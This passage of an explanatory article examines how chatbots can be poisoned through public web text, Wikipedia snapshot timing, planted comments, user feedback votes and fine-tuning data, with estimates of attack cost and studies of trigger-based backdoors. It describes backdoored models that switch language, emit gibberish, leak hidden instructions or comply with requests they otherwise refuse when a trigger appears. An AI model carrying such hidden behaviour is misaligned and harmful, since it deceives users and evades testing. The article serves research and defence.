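# Poisoning chatbots through public data: disinformation, manipulation and how to test for robustness

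## How chatbots learn from public text, and what poisoning them means

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are each built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Much of the training text comes from the public web, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Since anyone can publish on the web, anyone can try to make chatbots repeat a falsehood, or favour a product or a government, by writing web pages.

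There are two main ways to poison a chatbot. Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Retrieval poisoning means placing text where a chatbot will find it when it searches while answering, without changing the model itself. Either could reach many people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026.

Suppose the Harlan Bridge, in a small town, passed its last safety inspection, but someone wants people to believe it failed. This person publishes the false claim on a web page.

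### From a web page to a pretrained model

Most companies keep the details of their training data private, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its open models, gives figures for nearly every step.

The first step is crawling, in which programs follow links across the web and save copies of the pages. The Olmo developers began with 104 collections of saved pages, containing 252.6 billion documents in total, from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives public web pages. Other developers run their own crawlers. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* lists crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and ByteDance. If the Harlan Bridge page is on a public site that crawlers visit, one of these collections may now include a copy of it.

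The Olmo developers then filtered out pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. A small program then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and the developers drew more heavily on some groups than on others (science and software gained most). No step checks whether a statement is true, so the bridge page would not be removed just for being false. Commercial developers probably don't check this either. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public forums, blogs and posts among the company's sources, and gives hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information as examples of what its filters remove.

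The Olmo training mix contained 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. Common Crawl's general web pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the separate Wikipedia and Wikibooks portion, which supplied 0.04%.

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, uses this text. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token more likely. After enough sentences in which the Harlan Bridge "failed" its inspection, "failed" becomes a more likely continuation. The model does not store the page as a file that someone could delete, but *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that models do reproduce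 some passages word for word.

One planted page among 3.87 billion probably has little effect on what a model learns about a much-discussed subject. But few people have written about the Harlan Bridge. A topic on which reliable sources have published little is called a data void, and a handful of planted pages may be most of the model's training material on it. A large training set also protects a model less than one might expect. In one experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to install a hidden behaviour.

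### Post-training, and the users' own votes

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or have a consistent way of speaking. Post-training, the later training on chosen examples and ratings, turns it into a chatbot. For *Olmo 3*, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that the developers spent on their larger model, and it had three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training program rewards those that score well.

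Post-training examples come from human trainers, other models and collections that developers share. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the public repository Hugging Face alone hosts over 100,000 datasets. Someone who contributes to such a dataset could include a sample conversation in which the "correct" answer is that the Harlan Bridge failed. Post-training uses far fewer examples than pretraining, so each one presumably has more influence. But post-training can also work against the attacker by weakening what the model learned from the web. Persistence is the part of a poisoning effect that remains after post-training.

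Users can supply training data too, often without thinking of it that way. OpenAI may train on their conversations unless they opt out, according to its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, and many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user can misuse such buttons. A model's answers vary by chance, so a user who prompts it for a false statement will sometimes get one. The user votes for the false answers and against the true ones, and training on those votes makes the model more likely to give the falsehood to all users. The researchers used this method to plant invented facts and false financial news, and to make a model more likely to write insecure code.

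It is less clear how far this applies to large commercial services. OpenAI did use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in a ChatGPT update of April 25, 2025, and later said this was one of several changes that together may have made the model too agreeable. But each voter would have much less influence when a company pools votes from hundreds of millions of people, so a campaign about the Harlan Bridge would probably need many accounts.

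### Searching while answering

Everything so far happens before the user asks anything. Many chatbots add a further step, called retrieval-augmented generation. As Sadeddine and colleagues describe it, the system fetches web documents that match the user's question, appends them to the question, and has the model write its answer from them. If a user asks whether the Harlan Bridge is safe and the search turns up the planted page, the model can summarise that page even if it was never in the training data.

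OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect pages for training and another, OAI-SearchBot, to find pages for ChatGPT's search results. Site owners can block either without blocking the other, but if a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes. A third program opens individual pages when a user's question calls for it.

The false claim can enter through web text, fine-tuning data, user feedback or retrieved pages, and the damage is much easier to undo in some cases than in others. If the town gets the planted page taken down, retrieval poisoning ends once the search system drops it. A claim that entered through training stays in the parameters until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Users are also more likely to catch a retrieved falsehood, because the chatbot can link to the page, although its summary may misrepresent what the page says. An answer that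 comes from training alone usually has no link to check.

### What counts as poisoning and what does not

Disinformation means false claims spread with intent to deceive. A news site that reports that the bridge failed, knowing that it passed, is spreading disinformation even if no chatbot ever uses the page. It is also poisoning if the publisher posted the page to change chatbots' answers. Outsiders often can't establish that motive, as with the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The pages could have the same effect on a model whatever the motive. Publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models take it up is called LLM grooming.

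Manipulation is broader than disinformation. It means steering what people believe or choose by hidden or deceptive means, whether or not the individual statements are false. For example, a company might pay for dozens of accurate reviews of its kettle that mention neither the kettle's faults nor the payment, so that chatbots will recommend it. This is poisoning, even though a fact-checker would find nothing in the reviews to correct.

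A user who asks a chatbot for a propaganda article about the Harlan Bridge and gets one is misusing the chatbot rather than poisoning it. Nobody has changed the model or the pages it searches, and the user is not deceived. If the user publishes the article, it can become planted text, and Sadeddine and colleagues warn that LLMs make such material cheap to produce in quantity.

Honest errors are not poisoning either. If a local blogger confuses the Harlan Bridge with another bridge and a chatbot repeats the mistake, the answer is as wrong as a poisoned one, but nobody meant to deceive anyone. A developer may also slant its own model. Sadeddine and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. That may well be manipulation, but the developer chose it, and robustness against planted text would not prevent it.

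Data poisoning attacks differ mainly in who sees the effect. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, called the trigger. For example, a model with a backdoor could answer that the Harlan Bridge passed unless the question contains an odd string of characters, in which case it would answer that the bridge failed. Belief manipulation has no trigger, so the model's answers favour a claim or entity for every user who asks about it. The nearest term in the review by Fendley and colleagues is "identity trigger", which means that the attacker leaves the user's input unchanged. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because testers don't type the trigger. Testers can see the effects of belief manipulation, but they have trouble telling them from unintended errors.

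Researchers define poisoning differently. Fendley and colleagues count only attacks on training, which excludes retrieval poisoning. They also separate data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker hands over a finished model after controlling its training procedure, a control that someone who can only publish text doesn't have.

### Tay

The best-known early case of the public steering a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016 with the persona of a young American woman. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quoted the company's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, by which time it had posted tweets that denied the Holocaust and abused a game developer by name. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, report that Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets in total and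 that a second attempt a week later also ended quickly.

Microsoft's head of research blamed a coordinated attack, and users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan had traded methods for getting Tay to say offensive things. Sadeddine and colleagues accordingly list Tay as an example of data poisoning, which is only partly right. Many of the worst tweets came from users who told Tay to repeat a sentence, which is closer to misuse because a bot can repeat a sentence on command without learning it. Other offensive replies came without any such command, and Tay could plausibly have learned those from users. According to Ingram, Microsoft had also apparently set no filter on slurs. Neff and Nagy compare Tay with XiaoIce, the Microsoft chatbot whose technology Tay used. XiaoIce had 20 million registered users, mostly on Chinese social networks, and nothing similar had happened to it. Neff and Nagy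 conclude that the people and the platform mattered as well as the code.

Current chatbots do not learn from the public this directly. A conversation does not change the model's parameters, and OpenAI trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset, so a hostile crowd can't change ChatGPT overnight by talking to it. But other features have brought back some of Tay's exposure to the public. Training on users' votes lets them shape the model again, though more slowly and collectively, and web search lets a page published today affect answers as soon as the search system finds it.

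### Robustness

A chatbot is more robust against poisoning the less an attacker's planted text changes the answers users get. If the text is planted in training data, measuring robustness requires a clean baseline model, trained the same way but without that text. If the text is on a page the chatbot retrieves, the tester can use the same model and compare its answers with and without that page in the search results.

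A single answer is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a tester asks each model about the Harlan Bridge a hundred times in various wordings. The clean model reports a failed inspection in 3 answers, because of chance or the confused blogger, and the poisoned model does so in 40. The attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model shows the planted behaviour, is 40%, but the planted text accounts for only 37 percentage points of that.

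The result also means little unless we know how much text was planted. The usual measure is the poison rate, the share of training tokens or documents that is planted. A hundred planted pages in the *Olmo 3* mix would be one document in about 39 million, and their share of the tokens would depend on their length. This assumes that all hundred pages entered the training set. The inclusion probability is the chance that text planted on the web ends up in the finished training set. A model may give sound answers about the Harlan Bridge either because the planted pages never reached it or because they did and made little difference.

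## How planted text gets from the web into a training set

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set, and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* whether someone with little money and no inside access could do this. They found two ways to do it, both of which would have worked on datasets then in common use.

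### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each image. Anyone who trains on one downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can serve any image at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million. To see whether anyone still downloaded the images, they also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

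The other method works on text, so it matters more for chatbots. Wikipedia does not let crawlers copy its live site, but it publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which in 2022 came out on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page at the moment of copying. The copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. Roughly a third of reversions took longer than an hour, so an attacker who edited an article shortly before it was copied would have had a fair chance of getting the edit into the snapshot.

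Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit history, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles could have carried a malicious edit into the snapshot if an attacker had made one well-timed attempt on each. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, so nobody could edit every article, and the figure is better read as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Repeated attempts on one article would raise that chance. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Their median was 8.2%, higher than the English figure mainly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots.

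The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain had both a new owner and new images, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Six of the image datasets now include cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader discard any image that has changed since the list came out. This stops the attack but wastes many images. In the dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

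For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' reversions before release. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness and has since rebuilt part of the snapshot system, though apparently for reliability. Its engineers now generate some files from an internal data table, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), an entry in their public task tracker. They also added checksums to the new files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Checksums can show that a file has not changed since release, but they can't detect a bad edit already in it. In January 2026 Wikimedia cut the snapshots to one a month. But the standard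 file of current article text still comes from the old system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The timing attack may therefore still work, since that is the obvious file to train on.

Wikipedia is also a tiny part of a modern training set compared with Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues thought Common Crawl would be harder to protect, since it has no trusted original to compare pages against and no editors to catch bad changes. It is harder to target, too, because an attacker can't know which pages will end up in a particular training set. The useful quantity for the open web is therefore the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted page is included.

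### HALFLIFE: estimating the inclusion probability

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated it for a method open to almost anyone, which is posting comments on other people's web pages. Their attacker can run a program that posts comments automatically, but doesn't know which pages a developer will use and has no access to the developer's systems. They call the analysis HALFLIFE, and it multiplies three probabilities:

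P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an attacker can place text on a page. P(captured) is the chance that the placed text survives after a crawler saves the page and a program extracts the plain text from it. P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted page passes the developer's filters. The second and third probabilities are calculated only over pages that passed the previous step.

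For the first factor, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection for signs of a comment system. They found comments on 3.4%, so P(injectable) = 0.034.

For the second, they worked on their own machines, replacing the comments on saved web pages with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the extraction program that the Olmo developers had used, which removes menus, navigation and other text outside the main content, and sometimes removes comments too. The planted comments remained in 71.9% of cases, so P(captured) = 0.719.

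The last factor is the share of pages that pass three filters, again from the Olmo pipeline. Rules on blocklisted sites, length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. English-language filters kept 40.4% of those. A small classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality, and 47.1% met the threshold for their topic. Together, the filters kept 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 0.055 of the pages, or about 55 in every 1,000.

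Multiplying the three rates gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%. Of 100,000 crawled pages, 3,400 have comments, about 2,440 of those would keep a planted comment through extraction, and about 130 would reach the training set.

Pages with planted comments passed the filters slightly less often than pages with their original comments, at 5.5% against 7.2%. Graf and colleagues do not consider this a significant effect. Even if the difference is real, a filter that lowers an attacker's success by a quarter is a weak defence. The filters judge the whole page, and most of the page is an ordinary article that the attacker didn't write.

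An attacker who wants *n* planted documents in the training set has to try about *n* / P(include) pages. Planting 250 documents, which was enough for a backdoor in one experiment, would take 250 / 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. The attacker's program can skip the 96.6% of those pages that have no comments, so it would have to post only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments.

### What doesn't get through: advertisements and gibberish

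Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to automated advertising and found that it fails at the second factor. Its apparent advantages over comments are that an ad network fills the space without the site owner's approval and that anyone can buy space on a very large number of pages. But the ad loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. They examined over a million ad slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders. They found no text ads.

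Some crawlers do run the code, so Graf and colleagues also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots then filled, but about three quarters of them held frames whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser, only Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. P(captured) is therefore close to zero for this kind of advertising. Sponsored articles are different because the site publishes them as ordinary text. Graf and colleagues left them out because the site owner has to agree to each one, which makes them hard to place in bulk.

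After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed every filter, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The paraphrasing almost completely removed the stranger kinds of poison. Random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that repeated the question word for word survived in 1.0%. In planted conversations designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of cases but the trigger phrase in only 6.7%, and losing the trigger would disable most backdoors.

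Plain claims survived rewriting much more often. When the planted text said that one company or product was better than another, 65.3% of the rewritten documents still contained the claim. This is expected, since a good paraphrase should keep the meaning, and a false sentence about the Harlan Bridge would usually survive too. If a developer rewrote its entire training set this way, an attacker who wanted 250 documents carrying the claim would need to try about 290,000 pages instead of 190,000.

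### How much to trust the 0.13%

Nobody has checked the estimate by planting comments on live websites. Graf and colleagues decided against it because it could harm the sites and their users. The closest thing to a field test comes from people who dislike AI companies and set up their own web pages to sabotage training. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of several such projects, including Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors, and Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated nonsense.

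Zhang and colleagues checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had said were serving such material. Three of them had got 564 distinct documents into Common Crawl between January and June 2026. Another 4,353 came from two sites run by the developer of a similar maze program. This is a change from 2023, when Carlini and colleagues could find no attacks.

Pages saved by Common Crawl must still pass filters to reach a training set, so Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. Common Crawl had saved 36 Nepenthes pages in the two crawls they checked, and they found one of those pages in FineWeb. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters lets through 3.0% of saved Nepenthes pages, or about one in 36. A single page is thin evidence, but it suggests that running public filters on saved pages, as HALFLIFE also does, gives roughly the right answer.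 The result doesn't help estimate P(injectable), because the people who put the text on these pages owned them.

P(injectable) is probably the weakest of the three numbers. Graf and colleagues counted pages that have comments, but many of those pages would not accept one from a stranger. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without creating an account. An attacker can create accounts, but that takes more effort. Graf and colleagues confirmed that a comment posted to a test copy of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, shows up in the extracted text, but they had set that copy to accept anonymous comments. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that, on a real site, a spam filter blocks the comment or a moderator deletes it before the next crawl. It also doesn't account for whether a crawler returns after the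 comment is posted, since Common Crawl had already saved every page in the sample.

The choice of pipeline also matters. Zhang and colleagues ran the same raw Common Crawl pages through reconstructions of three public pipelines. The FineWeb reconstruction kept 8.7% of the pages, C4's kept 15.3% and DCLM's kept only 0.2%. Each pipeline extracts text differently, so P(captured) would also change.

The table below shows roughly how much these things matter. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest of Graf and colleagues' values. The two rows for other pipelines assume that pages with comments pass the filters at the same rate as ordinary pages, and the row on deletion is a made-up example.

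| Assumption | Inclusion probability | Pages to try for 250 documents | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues' values | 0.13% | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Only pages that need no account | 0.03% | 820,000 | 6,300 |
| Sites delete nine in ten planted comments before the crawl | 0.013% | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| C4's filters | 0.37% | 67,000 | 2,300 |
| DCLM's filters | 0.005% | 5.1 million | 170,000 |

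The inclusion probability varies by a factor of about 75 between C4 and DCLM alone, so 0.13% is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for one pipeline. Still, if 250 documents are enough, someone with automated tools and some patience could manage even the worst case in the table.

The effect of deduplication is harder to assess. It removed nothing in the HALFLIFE simulation, but the Olmo developers lost three quarters of their remaining documents at that step. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset made from twelve years of Common Crawl, removing exact copies left 22.4% of the documents. The results probably differ because Graf and colleagues sampled one crawl, while developers combine many crawls that contain the same pages. Combining crawls could help an attacker, since each new crawl is another chance to capture the comment. It could also hurt the attacker, because a program that merges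 near-identical copies of a page may keep an older one from before the comment appeared.

The largest unknown is what commercial developers do. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a partial view of one company's pipeline. Reflection trained its first open model on 23.8 trillion tokens, about four times the size of the *Olmo 3* mix, and curated web pages, code, and scientific text and PDFs separately. All three factors could well differ in a commercial pipeline, and nobody outside OpenAI or Google can say what they are for those companies.

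Finally, the threshold of 250 documents comes from work on backdoors and may not apply to beliefs. The lowest poison rate in Graf and colleagues' own training experiments on belief manipulation was 0.001% of training tokens. In a training set as large as that of *Olmo 3*, this would be about 59 million tokens, or some 1.2 million comments of the length they tested. An attacker would have to post about 30 million comments to get that many included. If the share of planted text matters more than the number of documents, changing what a large model believes through comments alone looks far harder than the 190,000 pages suggest. It might still be feasible for a subject like the Harlan Bridge, because there is little other text about it to outweigh.

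### Defences, and the factor each one lowers

Because the three factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the inclusion probability, and the different parties can act without coordinating. Site owners have the most control over P(injectable). They can require an account, limit how quickly one visitor can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Many of the sites run on WordPress, so stricter default settings there could do more than thousands of owners acting individually. Owners also have their own reasons to want less spam, an incentive that most defences against poisoning don't offer.

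Developers can lower P(captured) with what Graf and colleagues call comment-aware extraction. The extraction program would identify the comment section and either drop it or pass it to separate, stricter filters. Dropping all comments would bring the inclusion probability for this attack close to zero, but it would also remove a great deal of genuine discussion, and OpenAI, for one, lists public forums among its sources. Separate filters seem the better compromise. The public pipelines that Graf and colleagues discuss do neither, and mostly evaluate each page as a whole.

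The remaining proposals lower P(not filtered). A provenance filter weights text by its source, and could give less weight to pages that anyone can write on without an account, but this would penalise many honest blogs. Zhang and colleagues suggest a narrower version, in which developers collect the addresses that anti-AI communities announce in public. All three addresses they traced into Common Crawl came from such posts. This version works only on people who announce what they are doing, which a government or company presumably would not do.

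Developers could also compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as higher risk. This resembles the waiting period that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia. They estimated that giving editors a day instead of five minutes to catch bad edits would raise the share caught from 50% to 90%. The gain on other sites would probably be smaller, because most have nobody watching for bad edits and nearly all new comments are honest. Comparing snapshots might be most useful for spotting campaigns that place similar text on many unrelated pages within a few weeks.

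Zhang and colleagues ran three published sets of poisoned examples and the clean originals through present filters, and the pass rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. They recommend checking whether the text is true, which would address the problem more directly but is difficult to automate. They asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output and scored the models' agreement with human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human annotators agreed with each other at 0.92. Better models may do better, but checking billions of pages would be expensive, and for obscure subjects such as a small-town bridge there may be no reliable source to check against.

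Carlini and colleagues raise the possibility of trusting only information that many independent websites agree on. This has the same weakness, because it would force an attacker to poison many sites on a well-covered subject but would do very little in a data void.

Defences aimed at comments do not help when the attacker owns the website. P(injectable) is then 1, and the planted text is the main content of the page, which extraction programs are designed to keep. A developer has only the filters to stop someone who publishes false claims about the Harlan Bridge on their own site.

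## Poisoning that acts only on a chosen phrase or task

The effect of planted training text depends on the attacker's goal. A backdoor is the easiest goal to measure, because a tester can type the trigger and see at once whether the attack worked. The figure of 250 documents comes from a study of backdoors, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

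### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker plants documents in which ordinary prose is followed by an odd string of characters and then random symbols. At first the model wrongly predicts more prose after the string, so training adjusts its parameters until the string makes random symbols more likely. Without the string, prose is still followed by more prose, even in the planted documents, so the model's other predictions hardly change.

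Clean documents do little to undo this. If the string is unusual enough, it appears in none of them, so they provide no examples of normal prose following it. This is probably the main reason a tiny share of poisoned documents can be enough.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, at least in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, each a reply to a user called Michael. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists. They contained no German words, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up another model's trait from such data when the two share a starting point. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had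 written for other users without the instruction. With these included, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists work by providing a contrast. When every example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the name, training can't separate the two and mostly ties German to the task. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German, so training ties German to the name instead. The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison. In a similar experiment, a smaller model was trained to answer like someone from the 19th century when it saw the trigger name. It did so in 77.3% of its responses to the name after training with 600 poisoned examples, and in 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data.

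Ordinary use and standard tests don't reveal a backdoor unless someone types its trigger. Souly and colleagues poisoned a model that still scored within one percentage point of the original on eight common benchmarks.

### The experiment behind the 250 documents

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

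The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers tested each of the three amounts with eight combinations of model and dataset size, and trained three models for each setup, for a total of 72.

The researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of clean text, with and without the trigger added at the end. They measured the perplexity of the output, which is low for normal prose and high for random symbols. Text was noticeably broken when the trigger raised perplexity by 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

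The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The same number of documents worked on the larger model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The figure of 250 is not a precise threshold, since it was the middle of the three amounts tested. According to charts published by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, the output of the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to break down after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. The true minimum for the larger models could therefore be well under 250.

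### A language switch, and compliance with refused requests

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also used poisoned data to make a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved point halfway through its training, and varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5% of the training sequences. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had trained on, and their share of the data made little difference.

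A language switch may take more than 250 poisoned sequences. In one variant, the researchers trained on batches made up entirely of poison, starting from early, middle and late points in Pythia's training. The attack worked well after four batches, or about 4,100 sequences, from all three starting points. An attacker who spread the poison over more batches would probably need fewer sequences, because the model would be adjusted more times for the same amount of poison. In both the gibberish and German attacks, the number of poisoned sequences needed stays roughly constant as clean data grows, though that number may differ between the two.

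The researchers then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate started near 100% in every version and fell slowly, at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison. They had only three versions to compare and did not try to explain the difference. Just after poisoning, strings that merely resembled the trigger sometimes caused German output too. Further clean training mostly stopped this, which would suit an attacker because it made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

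The third behaviour was compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. To produce it, Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta. Some examples showed a chatbot answering a harmful question that included the trigger, and an equal number showed it refusing a harmful question without the trigger. The rest were ordinary instructions. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

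They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples in total, success passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. A formula that the researchers fitted to these results shows how little the total matters:

attack success rate ≈ (2 / *n*)^(0.9^*b*)

Here *n* is the total number of training examples and *b* is the number of poisoned ones. As *b* grows, 0.9^*b* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. The constants are too rounded to give reliable absolute numbers, but the formula is useful for comparisons. Increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the *b* needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, mattered much more. Across the learning rates tested, the number of poisoned examples needed varied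 from 20 to 90.

The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 subsequent clean examples.

### Why 250 documents may not plant a political falsehood

Souly and colleagues planted three behaviours in language models: producing gibberish, switching languages, and complying with requests the models would otherwise refuse. Each appeared only after a trigger, and the figure of 250 poisoned documents applies only to the gibberish. The research did not show that 250 web pages can make a chatbot repeat a political lie, although people often cite it as if it had.

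Unlike a meaningless trigger, a planted falsehood also competes with other text in the training data. If the planted text claims that a famous bridge failed its inspection, the data may also contain thousands of pages saying that it passed, and those pages affect the same predictions. Outside a data void, the share of text on the subject that is planted therefore probably affects whether the attack works.

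Research on general damage to a model gives some indirect support for this. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed a power law in the poison rate ε, roughly *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* varied with model size and training length. So the share of poison matters when poison and clean text affect the same predictions. However, they did not measure beliefs, and they used much higher poison rates than backdoor research does.

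The experiment was also limited in scale. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while the *Olmo 3* mix has 5.93 trillion tokens. Anthropic's summary says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that using 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish does not prove that the same number could teach a leading model to steal data.

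Anthropic also argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting any text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

### What survives post-training

Souly and colleagues measured gibberish in models that had only been through pretraining, and nobody talks to those. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already followed several backdoors through to a finished chatbot. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization with clean data. Three of their attacks used a trigger. (A fourth, belief manipulation, did not.)

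The gibberish backdoor survived best. With the trigger, some of the finished chatbots answered every prompt with gibberish, and without it their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models. When the researchers lowered the poison rate, the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001% of training tokens, or one million tokens. A second backdoor, which made the model repeat its hidden instructions, also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more of those instructions than a hand-written prompt designed to do the same.

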